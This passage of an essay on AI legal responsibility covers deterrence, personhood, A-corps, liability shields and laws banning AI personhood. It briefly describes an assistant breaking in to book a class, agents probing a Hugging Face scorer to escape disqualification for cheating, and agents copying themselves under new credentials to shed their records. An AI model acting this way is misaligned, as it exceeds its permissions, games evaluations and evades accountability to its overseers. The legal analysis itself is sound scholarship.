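This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a being with its own feelings can be responsible. But a company's members have feelings. If Y's directors read about someone whose identity was stolen, they can feel ashamed, and their shame can change what Y does. The assistant has no members. Véliz could therefore accept that companies are responsible but deny that AI systems are, because a group can get its moral understanding from the people in it.

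### Punishing something that can be copied

Punishment has several purposes, and software fits some of them much better than others.

Deterrence doesn't require feelings. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that agents already adjust when something hinders their work, for example by moving it to the cloud when a computer is too slow. A competent agent that knows a penalty would interfere with its goal will avoid the penalty, even if it has no respect for the law.

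But the penalty has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are so hard to tell apart that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish them both. Copies of a model raise the same problem. A court would need to know whether two sessions share a goal or only their weights.

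Alice's assistant would be especially hard to deter. Its goal was to get her into a class that opened at midnight, and a fine the following month wouldn't stop it from achieving that. Penalties can also encourage evasion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face believed that a scorer would disqualify cheats, so many of them tried to find out how it worked.

*Incapacitation* means preventing further harm, and is the easiest purpose to achieve. Y can end a session or withdraw the assistant. But ending one session leaves the same tendency in every other, and withdrawing the assistant also stops millions of harmless errands. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people can keep running it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent that copies itself and gets new credentials to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its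 debts and reopens under another name. The paper suggests registering agents and recording which agent created which, so that a copy can't start with a clean record. None of these measures requires blaming the AI system.

*Retribution* gives wrongdoers what they deserve. Sparrow objected that we can't punish something that can't suffer. Leibo and colleagues report a suggestion that punishing a machine might still satisfy victims' need for justice. Dismissing an innocent engineer might satisfy it too, so the victims' satisfaction doesn't show that the machine deserved punishment. Even if AI systems could suffer, it would be unclear which one to punish, because a session that Y starts tomorrow will have the same weights as the one that broke in but will have had no part in the break-in.

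*Repair* can mean correcting the system or compensating the victim. Retraining may correct an AI system more directly than prison reforms a burglar, though the developer has to do the retraining and check that it worked. Compensation is a problem because the assistant owns nothing. For Z to get money from the assistant rather than from Y, the law would have to let the assistant own money.

### A bundle of rights and duties

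Lawyers call anything that can have legal rights and duties a legal person. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) follows the legal philosopher Visa Kurki in treating this status as a bundle of separate parts, including rights, duties, liability and the power to act in law. A company can own a house and sue its tenants, but it can't marry. A young child can also own a house, but needs an adult to manage it.

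Leibo and colleagues give two more unusual examples. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage the ship caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognize it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. The ship's status helps victims recover their losses, whereas the river's status is meant to protect the river itself, and neither required anyone to believe that the ship or river was conscious. Someone who thinks AI systems feel nothing can therefore support letting courts seize an agent's money without also supporting a right for the agent not to be switched off.

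### The case for limited status

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. People could then trace a certified action to the A-corp and its owners.

The A-corp is also meant to solve the problem of the twins. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the agents in charge of an A-corp would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Those that chose badly would lose their resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, so that fines could deter them. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and a badly run A-corp could do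 a lot of harm before it went out of business.

Others want AI systems to have a legal status mainly so that victims get paid. Mukherjee and Chang describe a proposal to make an advanced AI system a legal person that must carry insurance, with its creators liable only for egregious conduct. Leibo and colleagues are most concerned about agents without an identifiable owner. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner died, and anyone it harmed would have nobody to sue.

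### The case against it

In "Of, for, and by the people" (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warn that people could use AI persons as *liability shields*. Suppose a court awards Z £360,000, but Y has put the assistant into a separate company with £20,000 in the bank. If only that company is liable, Z doesn't receive £340,000 of the award, and Y keeps the profits from its other assistants.

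This has happened with other artificial persons. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts. In 1989, the House of Lords held that the creditors couldn't recover these debts from the member states, because the Council was a separate legal person.

Supporters of limited status can reduce this danger. Arbel and colleagues would allow A-corps' owners to be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that the law could create corporate structures for AI systems, but says any limit on liability should be transparent and follow the rules that bind other companies. The law could also require enough insurance to cover a loss like Z's. But if it required Y to buy that insurance instead, Z would be paid without the assistant becoming a legal person.

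Law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay make a similar point about intent. According to Mondaq, they distinguish an entity's status as a person from the attribution of its conduct to someone else. A court could treat the assistant's actions as evidence against Y without giving the assistant any status. They call personhood "a blunt instrument" for a job existing rules can do.

Agents without owners are the strongest case for legal personhood, because a court cannot attribute their conduct to anyone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to stop such agents from operating instead of granting them personhood. Each agent would need a registered owner, and if it lost contact with that owner, its credentials would expire and other systems would refuse to deal with it. This would work only where other systems checked credentials. Where they didn't, a court could still order the hosting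 company to stop running the agent, since software has to run on somebody's computers. The American government can also bring a case against money itself, as it did in *United States v. $124,700*, without treating the money as a person with rights.

### Laws that rule it out

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 it had decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites the legal scholar Baeyaert, who says governments are generally reluctant to grant such a status. He favours limited recognition in particular fields, with people ultimately liable.

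Some American states have prohibited legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's law of 2024 forbids government bodies to recognise AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient and to prevent them from owning property or managing companies.

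Such laws may not stop an AI system from acting through a company. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that American law might already allow this, because the rules for forming a limited liability company don't expressly require a human decision-maker. Someone could set up a company whose founding agreement commits it to doing whatever a certain program decides. The program would then make all the company's decisions, but the legal person would be the company, which these states already recognise.
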